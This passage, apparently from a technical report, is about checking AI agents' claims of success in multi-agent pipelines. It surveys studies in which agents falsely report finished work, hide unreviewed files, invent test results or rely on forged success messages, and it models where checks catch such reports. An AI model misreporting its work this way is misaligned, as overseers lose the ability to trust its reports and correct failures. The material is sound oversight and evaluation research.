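- It saw only the user's requests and the tools' outputs.
- It had to go through the conversation turn by turn.

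The best combination, Sonnet 4.5 without the closing message, reached an AUROC of 0.64, and several combinations scored below 0.5. Three of the judges also received the full task specification, which the agents hadn't seen. This raised Sonnet's AUROC from 0.58 to 0.63 and GPT-4o's from 0.49 to 0.53, but didn't change Llama's.

Advani's explanation is that judges take confident closing language as a sign of completion. Three of the judges, scoring the likelihood of failure from 0 to 1, gave runs with confident wording scores 0.27 to 0.36 lower than runs with an admission, whatever the actual outcome. But the closing message can't be the whole explanation, because removing it helped Sonnet only modestly and made DeepSeek-R1 slightly worse.

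With 10% of runs flagged, the best judge found 13% of the false successes, while the classifier found 72%. Of the judge's flags, 58% were correct, but the published figures imply that almost half the runs in its test were false successes, compared with 7% in the classifier's test. If 7% of the judge's runs had been false successes, it would still have found only about 15% of them, and about one in ten of its flags would have been correct.

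All five judges have successors, so these scores are a poor guide to how the best current model would do. LLM judges have also done better on other tasks. When Cao and colleagues used one to search for policy violations, few of its flags were false alarms.

Someone reading the transcript can't detect some false reports, such as the one in the online-shop test that was based on a forged success message. Reading the transcript is also unreliable if the agent has tampered with it.

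### The environment state

Inspecting the environment takes more work to set up because someone has to write a check for each kind of task and give it access to the right files or services.

*OpenComputer* (2026), a benchmark of tasks in 33 desktop applications, compares an LLM judge with scripts that read the applications' state. The judge read the agent's reasoning and actions, picked the steps most likely to matter, and looked at the screenshots from those steps. It could also request more screenshots. People judged 120 completed runs, and the LLM judge agreed with them on 95, while the scripts agreed with them on 113.

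Many of the judge's errors came from agent mistakes that are barely visible on screen. For example, an agent might type two values into one spreadsheet cell instead of two adjacent cells. This looks nearly right in a screenshot, but a script that reads the cells can detect it.

The scripts also needed checking. In a trial on 450 simple tasks, script errors caused 76 wrong verdicts. An automatic repair procedure fixed 68 of them. On the 120 runs, similar repairs raised the scripts' agreement with people from about 85% to 94%, so well over half of their lead over the judge came from debugging. The comparison also favours scripts because the benchmark excludes tasks they can't check reliably, such as determining whether an arrow in a diagram visually connects two particular boxes.

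An LLM judge with tools can also inspect the environment. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 516 recorded runs, covering web research, files and databases, and office software. For the last two groups, it replayed the agent's actions to rebuild the final state, which the judge could then query. Tools raised the judges' F1 score by 0.13 on average, to 0.72. That is still not a reliable check, since a judge that approved every run would score 0.67 if half the runs had succeeded.

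The transcript-only judges included Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1, but for cost reasons only GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek V3.2 got tools. A stronger model with tools might do considerably better. A judge with access to the evidence may still look in the wrong place, so a fixed script is usually safer where one is possible.

The final state can't show how the agent reached it. If the fixer's last edit happened to work, a fresh test run would pass and the invented test result would go unnoticed. To catch both kinds of false report, an orchestrator has to read the transcript and check the environment.

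### An agent that always reported progress

In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, Park and Choi (2026) kept the agent the same and changed only what its evaluator could see. They are independent researchers and describe the experiment as a pilot.

The agent had to edit a website's landing page, signup steps and text so that more visitors signed up. A program simulated the visitors. It checked whether the page had a clear call-to-action button and measured the page's size, the number of signup steps and the length of the text. From these it calculated how many of a fixed group of visitors would sign up. It used the same random numbers in every cycle, so chance couldn't make an improvement look like a loss.

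The simulator ran on a separate network that the agent couldn't reach. Before each run, Park and Choi confirmed that the agent couldn't fetch a secret string stored there. They also searched the agent's output for the string in every cycle and never found it.

In each cycle the agent proposed a change, and an evaluator accepted it or rolled it back. There were three kinds of evaluator:

- The first relied on the agent's own report.
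- The second was an in-band judge that used a stronger model than the agent. It read the complete files, the exact changes and its own past verdicts, and its prompt warned that decorative additions can reduce signups.
- The third was out-of-band and accepted a change only if simulated signups rose.

Each evaluator governed three runs of six cycles, for 54 cycles in total. The agent reported an improvement in all 54, but signups stayed the same or fell in 56% of them.

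| Evaluator | Changes accepted, of 18 | Accepted changes that lowered signups | Average signups at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's report | 18 | 10 | 76.7 |
| Strong in-band judge | 9 | 4 | 86.7 |
| Measured signups | 8 | 0 | 113.0 |

All runs started from an average of about 33 signups. The zero in the last row follows from the rule, because that evaluator could only accept increases. The in-band judge's error rate is 44% because 4 of the 9 changes it accepted were harmful. It accepted 5 of the 8 changes that raised signups and 4 of the 10 harmful ones, a difference that chance could easily produce.

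The judge's reasons were plausible. It accepted a styled banner with a list of benefits as a clean change that would make signing up easier, but signups fell by 23 because the banner made the page larger. It rejected two rewrites that would have added 15 and 16 signups because it suspected broken links. None of the material it could read showed how strongly page size affected signups in the simulation.

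Park and Choi then gave the agent and all three evaluators a goal that anyone could check in the files. The page needed a form, an email field, a submit button, exactly three steps and between 40 and 80 words of text. With this goal, the same in-band judge accepted every change that met an additional requirement and rejected every change that didn't. The evaluator that relied on the agent's report still accepted every change, even though half of them achieved nothing.

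Park and Choi also tested whether the out-of-band evaluator helped by giving the agent useful numbers. They removed the signup figures from its feedback, so that it returned only "accepted" or "rejected". Final signups averaged 110, compared with 113 when the feedback included the figures, so most of the benefit seems to have come from rejecting harmful changes.

The experiment used one agent model, one open-ended task and three runs per evaluator. Park and Choi also changed their main measure. Their draft plan counted only accepted changes with exactly zero effect as errors, and by that definition every evaluator's error rate on the signup task would have been zero. They disclose the change, and it is sensible to also count accepted changes that made things worse, but changing the measure makes the result exploratory.

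A more serious objection is that the researchers chose how the simulator weighs each property and hid the weights from the judge, so the judge was almost bound to fail. Park and Choi reply that real websites behave similarly. They cite research on online experiments in which, by some reports, about two thirds of the ideas that experts found plausible didn't improve the measured outcome. This research supports the direction of their result but not its size, which would change with the weights.

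### When a better judge is enough

Park and Choi conclude that for open-ended goals in the real world, improving the judge cannot replace access to the world. They also discuss an apparent counterexample from EvilGenie, a test of cheating by coding agents, in which an LLM judge was highly effective and hidden tests added little. The two results are compatible if a judge's success depends on whether the evidence is in the transcript. A coding agent that cheats usually leaves the cheating code where a judge can read it, but the files contain no record of future signups.

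Advani's results don't fit this division neatly. In τ²-bench, the tool calls determine the final state of the database, and some judges also had the task specification. Those judges had most of the information they needed and still did badly, so a better judge might help. How much it would help is unknown, because none of these studies ran the newest models on those transcripts.

A practical way to choose is to ask whether a careful person with unlimited time could settle the claim from the transcript alone. For the shop, the answers might be:

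| Claim | Could a careful reader settle it? | Suitable check |
|---|---|---|
| "I ran the tests after my last edit" | Yes, from the order of the tool calls | Ordinary code or an LLM judge |
| "The code rounds as the specification says" | Mostly, by working through the code | Run it on sample invoices |
| "The new version is live" | No, the transcript holds only what the deployment tool returned | Ask the server which version it runs |
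| "Fewer customers will complain" | No, the evidence doesn't exist yet | Count complaints over the following weeks |

The last claim requires an out-of-band check, but that check is slow and noisy. The simulated signups responded instantly and without random variation. With real customers, a rule that accepts only measured gains would reject some good changes by chance, and it would reject all maintenance work that leaves the numbers unchanged.

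An out-of-band check can also measure the wrong thing. One change in the pilot removed email verification for visitors who signed up. Signups rose by 7, so the simulator counted the change as an improvement. The in-band judge had rejected it because it would inflate the count with unverified users, which is a good reason in a real business. It can therefore be worth keeping a judge alongside a measurement, to catch cases where the measurement rewards the wrong thing.

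### Linking each claim to its evidence

Even when a transcript contains the evidence, someone has to find it. Kim, Miao and Liu (2026), in *LEDGER*, describe a tool that links the claims in a report to the actions behind them. It runs beside an unmodified coding agent and works as follows:

1. It records each user message, tool call and tool result, and copies the full transcript.
2. Ordinary code turns the transcript into a list of records in their original order and marks any entries it doesn't recognize.
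3. A model groups related records, such as a command and its output, and adds entries for files, tables, plots and other products of the work.
4. The model sorts the groups into phases: context, planning, inspection, execution, validation and claims.
5. It adds labelled links. For example, a command "produces" a file, a change is "checked by" a test, and a result "supports" a claim.
6. A reviewer starts from a claim in the final report, follows the links backwards, and opens the original records.

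In one case study, an agent added a function to NetworkX, a library for working with networks. The first version of the function passed its tests. The agent then looked at how similar functions handle missing points in a network, added a safeguard and a test for it, and ran the tests again. The final report mentioned one passing run, but the record showed which behaviour each run covered.

The fixer claims that all tests pass, but a reviewer who followed the links from that claim would find the failed run in seconds, without reading the whole transcript.

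Kim and colleagues give two case studies but no error rates, so the links' accuracy is unknown. Only the first two steps are fixed procedures; a model infers the rest and may attach a claim to the wrong test. The tool therefore keeps the original records one click away, and Kim and colleagues call the result an aid to auditing, not a source of truth.

If the fixer cites a tool call number for each claim, much of this inference becomes unnecessary. Ordinary code could confirm that the call exists, that its result shows what the fixer says, and that no edit came after it. This simpler version is untested, and a person or a judge would still have to decide whether the cited result is enough to support the claim.

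Numbers are easier to trace to their source than sentences. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) searched each run for the origin of every correct value in the agent's answer. A value could come from a command's output, from an input file or the prompt, or from text the agent typed by hand, or it could have no origin they could find. A model judge settled unclear cases by a majority of three votes. Across 97 professional tasks, the share of runs containing required values that the agent had copied or written without any traceable calculation ranged from 10% for Claude Opus 5 to 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

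An agent that types an invented total into a script and has the script print it would usually pass this check. When the researchers planted correct values with no origin in clean runs, the method flagged 36 of 38, but it flagged only 2 of 45 when a script in the run wrote the planted value.

### Re-running the grader before calling a report false

If a check contradicts an agent's report, the check may be the one at fault. Sediqin and colleagues therefore run a benchmark's grader again before they count a claim of success as false:

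1. They list every test in the grader's code that can force the score to zero. A model sorts these by what they protect: the result itself, a rule about method, or packaging such as a file name.
2. They run the grader again on the agent's saved output. If several tests fail, the most serious one decides the verdict.
3. A program searches the agent's last message for phrases that claim success.
4. They count the claim as false only if the second grading reproduces a real failure. If the grader can't run again, the claim stays unconfirmed.
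5. A model judge reviews each false claim by majority vote and decides whether a concrete defect lies behind it, such as a missing file or a wrong value.

The last step changes how serious the results look. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made confirmed false claims on 55 of 97 tasks, the most of any model, but 29 of those involved no concrete defect. In those cases, the agent typically said that every check had passed although its own figures fell slightly short of the standard.

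The second grading seldom cleared an agent. Across the five models in the main study, it turned only 8 recorded failures into passes, about 4% of all failures. It turned 36 of 102 recorded passes into failures. A second run is therefore at least as useful for accepted work as for rejected work. (It doesn't prove which grade is right. The grader gave the same verdict on all five repeats, so chance is an unlikely cause, but the conditions of the original grading may have differed.)

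Sediqin and colleagues also reran the agents on the same tasks to see whether they got similar scores. Of 84 recorded passes, 19 held up under all four checks: repeated grading, tracing of values, review of claims and repeated runs. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, 76 of 180 did. The other reports could still be true, because an agent that succeeds three times in five can produce a correct patch, and the count also excludes any task whose grader couldn't run again.

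Outside a benchmark there is usually no grader to reuse, but acceptance tests can take its place. Suppose the deployer reports that the new version is live, but a check finds the old one. The check may have read a cached page, so the orchestrator should keep the release on hold, query the server directly, and record the report as false only if the second check also finds the old version. If the server doesn't answer, the orchestrator should record the report as "unconfirmed".

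### Research and writing

A research summary or an essay can't be checked against a database. For such work, *Evidence-Ledger Adjudication for Claim-Evidence Traceability* (2026) proposes a ledger that records each claim with a packet of evidence. An adjudicator reads the packet, chooses a label for how the evidence relates to the claim, gives a reason, and tells the author what to review. Another reader can then dispute a single entry without rechecking the whole text, though the ledger doesn't establish that a claim is true.

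Breaking a text into claims also reveals that many of them do have something to check against. Suppose the shop asks an agent whether it should show prices with tax included:

| Claim in the agent's report | What can check it | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| "Seven of ten competitors include tax" | Saved copies of the ten pages | Whether those ten are typical |
| "Refunds rose 12% last month" | The same query, run again on the shop's data | What caused the rise |
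| "I read all 40 complaints" | The tool results in the transcript | Whether the agent understood them |
| "Customers would trust us more" | Nothing yet | The whole claim, until someone runs a trial |

Evidence deserves some suspicion if the agent that wrote the report also chose the evidence, because that agent could include three sources that agree with the report and leave out a fourth that doesn't. A second agent that searches without seeing the first agent's sources may find the omitted one, though it will repeat part of the work.

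Part of *AJ-Bench* covers this kind of checking by letting judges search the web to verify individual items in research answers, such as a release date. People supplied the correct verdicts for most of these 61 tasks, but a majority vote of six language models supplied them for the 9 broadest, so Shi and colleagues were partly measuring whether judges agree with other judges.

Repeated scoring by a model can mislead when the only evidence left is an opinion of quality. Park and Choi cite an experiment in which a model revised essays over several rounds to raise their scores from a model evaluator. The scores rose while the essays' quality stagnated or declined. An orchestrator that asks for revisions until the score is high enough could therefore end up with a worse essay that is reported as better. Having a person compare the first and last drafts, without knowing which is which, is slower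 but gives evidence that doesn't depend on the score.

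## How false reports pass through a pipeline, and where to put checks

Checking every report thoroughly is impractical in most systems. The best places for checks depend on how a false report spreads and how much damage it does before anyone notices.

### One false "done" in four layouts

In a chain, each agent starts from the previous agent's output. Suppose a third agent, the notifier, comes after the fixer and the deployer and emails customers that their invoices are now correct. The deployer releases the code and reports "deployed, tests passed" to the notifier, repeating the fixer's false claim that all tests pass. The deployer ran no tests, but the notifier now has the claim from an agent that handled the code.

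If an orchestrator directs all the workers, it may write "rounding fixed and tested" in its plan and copy that line into its instructions to the deployer, the notifier and the agent that updates the help pages. The claim reaches three agents in one step, and none of them sees the fixer's own message. But every report passes through the orchestrator, so a single check there can stop a false one.

A hierarchy adds more summaries, which can turn an accurate report into a false one. Suppose the fixer accurately reports that the tests pass for euro invoices but wouldn't run for other currencies. A team lead merges this with four other reports and tells the orchestrator that the invoice work is finished and tested. The orchestrator then tells the shop's owner that the release is ready. The team lead was the last agent to see the caveat, so anyone checking after that point needs the fixer's original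 report or access to the environment.

On a shared board, agents post results to a common store and pick up work from it. The fixer posts `tests: passed`, and two other agents repeat this in their own entries. A fourth agent then finds three matching entries, although all three come from the fixer's unsupported statement. In the review *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) notes that shared systems can keep errors local if they preserve state labels and provenance (a record of where each entry came from).

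Jarmak also proposes a rule that works in all four layouts. An agent's own report can move an attempt only to "outcome ready", and the task counts as complete only after independently observed evidence confirms it. In the shop, the fixer could mark its attempt "outcome ready", but only the code that reruns the tests could mark the task complete, and the deployer would wait for that.

### Following a planted claim

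Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, planted one false claim in groups of agents and tracked how many adopted it. An agent counted as having adopted the claim if its output stated it or relied on it, but not if it mentioned the claim in order to reject it. They then fitted a simple model of contagion to the results:

| Layout | Agents holding the claim at the end | Chance that one message passes it on | Chance per round that an agent drops it |
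|---|---|---|---|
| One central agent | 100% | 67% | 0% |
| Layers in sequence | 92% | 92% | 0.5% |
| Layers with sideways links | 82% | 85% | 2% |
| Decentralized | 98% | 37% | 2.5% |

The last column matters most for placing checks. Agents almost never dropped the claim once they had adopted it, so waiting for later stages to correct an error would have achieved little. In the decentralized layout, each message was much less persuasive, but agents heard the claim from several others. At 37% per message, an agent that hears it from three others has a $1 - 0.63^3$, or 75%, chance of adopting it in that round. (The last two columns come from fitting curves to group averages, so they don't directly measure what any single agent did.)

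Xie and colleagues also derive a warning sign for early growth:

$$\beta\,\rho(A) > \delta$$

Here $\beta$ is the chance that a message passes the claim on, $\delta$ is the chance that an agent drops it, and $\rho(A)$ measures how strongly messages circulate in the network. In a one-way chain nothing circulates, so $\rho(A)$ is zero and the test never gives a warning. A false claim can still travel from the first agent to the last, so this test isn't a reliable way to decide whether a pipeline needs checks.

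The differences between layouts may not carry over to another system. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) derives formulas in which an error's spread also depends on where it enters and which agent's output counts as the result. In the shop, a false claim from the fixer can affect every later step, while one from the notifier comes after the release.

Xie and colleagues planted false claims about a task's content. A search found no experiment in which researchers planted a false "done" and counted how often an orchestrator noticed. The nearest evidence comes from the orchestrators that followed risky advice after another subagent had contradicted it. In one run that Mao and colleagues describe, a subagent returned a response that never entered the evidence the orchestrator compared. Checks by other subagents still prevented the dangerous step. A correction therefore has to reach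 the orchestrator and influence its decision.

*Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (2026) follows one claim chosen in advance and records when agents receive it, use it, pass it on or explicitly correct it. A builder can do the same by planting a false "all tests pass" in a test copy of their own system. This would show which agents repeat the claim and whether any of them asks for the test results.

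### What delegation did to honesty about gaps

Smyth and colleagues tested delegation directly with OverclaimBench's file reviews. They ran six models on the same five scenarios, 20 times under each of two instructions. One instruction required the agent to use subagents for substantial parts of the review, and the other told it to do all the work itself. The agents complied in all 1,200 runs.

| | No subagents | Subagents required |
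|---|---|---|
| Files touched, on average | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Distinctive lines read | 67.0% | 87.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete reviews | 342 of 600 | 195 of 600 |
| Incomplete reviews that hid the gap | 80.7% | 93.8% |

Delegating to subagents clearly improved the reviews. But among the reviews that stayed incomplete, the share with misleading reports rose, ranging from 83% to 100% across the six models. The number of misleading reports fell by a third, from 276 without subagents to 183 with them, but their share rose because honest admissions fell much further, from 66 to 12.

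If an orchestrator had assumed that a review was complete whenever its report mentioned no gaps, it would have been right 48% of the time for reviews done without subagents and 69% of the time for reviews done with them, assuming that no complete review reported a gap. Delegation therefore made the typical report more reliable but removed most of the warnings about the gaps that remained.

The 83% figure is for Claude Opus 5, which left only six delegated reviews incomplete. The increase in misleading reports was statistically clear only for the three Claude models. The three GPT models already hid the gap in 93% to 96% of incomplete reviews without subagents, so their rates had little room to rise. Delegation also completed many reviews that would otherwise have stayed incomplete. The reviews that were still incomplete may therefore come from a different mix of scenarios, which could explain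 part of the increase.

Smyth and colleagues pooled the files that the main agent and its subagents had read, so the results don't show where a caveat disappeared. A subagent may have failed to report unopened files, or the main agent may have left them out of the summary. The runtime could use the tool records to list unopened files and attach the list to the final report, so that no agent has to pass it on. The experiment didn't test this precaution.

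The warning about relayed claims in Claude Opus 5's system card suggests that the main agent is sometimes responsible, though the evidence is indirect. Anthropic had another model, Claude Mythos 5, compare a draft of the card's alignment section with the company's internal discussions. Mythos 5 pointed out that the draft didn't cover how Opus 5 behaves when it directs other agents, and based its warning about relayed claims on internal reports and preliminary measurements. Anthropic called the review "broadly reasonable" and plans to study multi-agent settings, but gives no rate for this behaviour.

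A model that reports its own work more truthfully may still trust others' reports too much. According to Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.1 is less likely than earlier models to claim falsely that it has completed a task, but somewhat more likely than Opus 5 to accept unverifiable claims of authorization. So if a subagent reports that the shop's owner has approved a rollout, the orchestrator should check the owner's original approval.

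### Verification failures in earlier systems

Unchecked reports were already a problem in earlier multi-agent systems. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) examined seven frameworks and sorted the failures into a taxonomy called MAST. A later version covers 1,642 transcripts and 14 kinds of failure. Verification problems made up 23.5% of the failures: runs that ended too early (6.2%), missing or incomplete verification (8.2%), and incorrect verification (9.1%).

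In the largest of these groups, the system had a check, but it gave the wrong result. Cemri and colleagues found that many verifiers were superficial. Task success rose by 15.6% when they added a check against the overall goal to ChatDev, a system whose agents play roles in a software company.

MAST is now mostly useful as a list of failures to look for. Its percentages are shares of the failures in systems from 2025 or earlier, so they don't measure how likely a current agent's report is to be false. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) finds that three of MAST's categories, including repeated steps and lost conversation history, require a shared process and don't arise when each agent keeps its own context. Failing to ask for clarification is a more serious problem in those systems.

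Agents still don't check earlier stages enough. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting pipeline in which later agents committed to a confident probability without checking whether earlier agents' evidence had any substance. This is a single case study, but a release pipeline could fail in the same way if the deployer sees a field called "test evidence" and doesn't read what it contains.

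### Five stages and one hidden failure

Small error rates add up along a chain. Suppose each of five stages fails 20% of the time and reports 45% of its failures as successes. If the system repairs every failure an agent admits, each stage leaves a hidden failure with probability 0.20 × 0.45 = 0.09. The chance that the final result rests on at least one hidden failure is

$$1 - 0.91^5 \approx 0.38$$

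A check that catches 70% of false reports reduces the hidden failures at its stage from 9% to 2.7%. With such a check at every stage, the overall chance falls to $1 - 0.973^5$, or about 13%. Other arrangements give different results:

| Checks, each catching 70% | Chance of a hidden failure in the result |
|---|---|
| None | 38% |
| One stage only | 33% |
| All five stages | 13% |
| One test of the final result | 11% |

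A single test at the end does slightly better than five checks along the way, because it can catch a bad result whichever stage caused it. An end-to-end test is therefore a good check to add first. For the shop, this could mean using the complete new version to calculate a sample invoice in each currency.

Earlier checks are still worthwhile. A test after the rollout comes too late for customers who have already received wrong invoices, and a false report from the first stage wastes the work of the other four. The final test may also catch much less than 70%. For example, if an agent claims to have reviewed all the code for security flaws, correct invoices are almost no evidence that it did.

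### When every agent runs on the same model

The calculation assumes that hidden failures at different stages are independent. If all the agents run on the same base model, though, a task that one agent fails at may be one the others fail at too. Suppose one task in five is hard and has hidden failures at 41% of stages, while the rest have them at 1%. The average is still 9%, but the chance of a hidden failure in the result is 5% for ordinary tasks and 93% for hard ones. Across all tasks it is 22%, which is lower than under independence, but the failures are concentrated in the hard tasks, where checks are also most likely to fail.

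A checker built on the same model as the agent it checks may have the same weakness. Suppose its developer plants faults evenly across all tasks, and the checker catches 70% of them overall, but 85% on ordinary tasks and 10% on hard ones. Most real false reports come from the hard tasks, so putting this checker at every stage lowers the overall chance of a hidden failure only from 22% to 19%.

A second checker helps only if it catches false reports that the first one misses. Two independent checks that each catch 70% of false reports would together catch 91%, but two copies that miss the same faults would still catch 70%. Using a model from another developer may reduce the overlap, though the three estimators that Kaddour and colleagues tested came from different developers and still shared most of their wrong predictions. A test run doesn't rely on a model's judgment at the moment of checking,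 but if the fixer wrote the tests, they may have the same gaps as its code.

### When a check should look

The timing of a check matters as well as its place in the pipeline. *Incident-Arena* (2026) tests agents on faults in running software. In one trial, an outside process restored a database fault about once per second, so no repair could last. The agent reported the fault as resolved in 11 of 17 runs. Each time, its test write to the database had succeeded just before the fault came back. The benchmark's outcome checks rejected all 11 reports. Without the recurring fault, all 17 agents repaired the database and reported it correctly.

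Services that spread data over several sites cause a similar problem, because a change reaches some sites before others. In *When the Consumer Is an Agent*, Orzechowski, Słota and Kitowski (2026) had seven models copy files to a site or delete them everywhere, with 30 seconds for each task. Of 56 copying runs with no deliberate fault, 23 missed the deadline, and a system that trusted the agents' reports would have accepted 21 of those. It would also have accepted 12 of the 16 deletions that missed the deadline. Checking the service's state once, when the agent reported, still let through 9 of those 16.

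Orzechowski and colleagues put a gate between the agent and whoever receives its report. Before the agent starts, an operator writes down the required state and the deadline. A separate program reads the state every three seconds and releases the report only if the required state was reached by the deadline. If the command was valid but the service is slow, the system waits and checks again. If the agent never issued a valid command for the right target, the system calls the agent again. Some agents, for example, had used a site's display name where the service needed an internal identifier, and the service accepted the call without error but changed nothing.

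In the gated runs, later observations contradicted none of the accepted reports, and the system marked tasks it couldn't resolve as unverified. However, the later observations used the same condition as the gate, so they couldn't reveal a badly written condition. For example, a copy counted as complete when the file had the right number of bytes, so a damaged file of the right size would pass both checks.

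For the shop, a check that the new version is live should query every server repeatedly over a few minutes. The deployer's report can start that check, and the notifier should wait until the check ends.

### A rule for placing a check

A check is worth its cost if the loss it prevents, on average, is larger than what it costs to run:

$$q \times c \times L > k$$

Here $q$ is the chance that the report is false, $c$ is the share of false reports the check catches, $L$ is the loss from acting on a false report, and $k$ is the resources the check uses. In the five-stage example, 9 of every 89 success reports are false, so $q$ is about 10%.

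Suppose 10% of reports are false and a $2 check catches 70% of them. If a false report would cause a $200 loss, the check prevents an average loss of 0.10 × 0.70 × $200 = $14, so it is well worth running. If the loss would be $10, the check prevents only $0.70 on average, and the orchestrator should skip it. The check breaks even at a loss of about $29.

$L$ should include only the loss that this check can prevent. If a later test would find the same fault before the rollout, then $L$ is the cost of the work wasted in between, not the cost of wrong invoices. False alarms make checking more expensive. If the check wrongly rejects 5% of true reports, and each rejection wastes $10, that adds $0.45 to the average cost and raises the break-even loss to $35.

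Applied to the shop with invented but plausible figures, and the same $2 check that catches 70%, the rule gives:

| Report | Chance it is false | Loss if false | Average loss prevented | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm still looking for the bug" | 10% | $1 | $0.07 | Accept |
| "I updated the change notes" | 10% | $10 | $0.70 | Check a sample |
| "All tests pass on this version" | 10% | $200 | $14 | Check every time |
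| "The backup is complete, so the old invoices can go" | 1% | $50,000 | $350 | Never act on it alone |

The rule doesn't justify checking every update to the change notes, but an occasional audit shows whether the estimate of 10% still holds. The tests are worth rerunning every time. The backup report is the least likely to be false but needs the strongest safeguards, because if the backup doesn't exist, nobody can restore the deleted invoices. The orchestrator should restore part of the backup in a separate location and ask a person to approve the deletion.

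Jarmak recommends permanently requiring human approval for irreversible actions with serious consequences, however many routine successes the system has had. The approval step must also be able to stop the action. In Jarmak's systems, scripts could bypass an approval queue when certain components were missing. Another check was supposed to block code changes until someone had reproduced the fault, but it let changes through when a program it needed wasn't installed. A builder can look for such weaknesses in a test copy by submitting a false report, then removing something the check depends on and submitting the report again.

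### Estimating the rates from audits

A builder can estimate $q$ for one kind of report by checking a random sample as thoroughly as possible and counting the false ones. If 10 of 100 are false, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 17%, which is precise enough for many decisions. Anywhere in that range, the $2 check is worthwhile for losses above $52 and not worthwhile for losses below $16.

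Audits can't justify removing the check on the backup, though. With $50,000 at stake, the check is worth dropping only if fewer than one report in 17,500 is false. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 52,000 audits with no false reports. Jarmak warns that a deployment may never collect enough observations of rare, costly failures, in which case a clean local record doesn't justify giving the agent more freedom.

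Estimating $c$ is harder because it requires finding false reports that the usual check missed. In one of Jarmak's examples, 20 of 1,000 items are defective. A random sample of 100 would contain about two of them, so if the check missed one, the measured detection rate would drop from 100% to 50%. Auditing more of the suspicious reports helps, as long as the builder corrects the estimate for the uneven sampling.

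Suppose a cheap check flags 100 of 1,000 reports. The builder audits 50 flagged reports and finds 20 false ones, then audits 50 of the others and finds one:

| | Reports | Audited | False in the audit | Estimated false in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 100 | 50 | 20 | 40 |
| Not flagged | 900 | 50 | 1 | 18 |

The estimate is 58 false reports in 1,000, or 5.8%. Dividing the 21 false reports by the 100 audits would have given 21%. The check flagged an estimated 40 of the 58, or 69%. This figure is uncertain, since one more false report among the 50 unflagged reports audited would have lowered it to 53%. Most further auditing should therefore go to unflagged reports.

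Records for different kinds of action should stay separate, because a hundred accurate reports about change notes are no evidence that reports about backups are accurate. The audit should also include timed-out and rejected tasks, because leaving them out makes the agent look better than it is. As Jarmak points out, a track record applies to one combination of model, prompt and surrounding software. When the shop upgrades the fixer's model, the old estimate is only a starting point, and the orchestrator should check more reports until new audits replace it.
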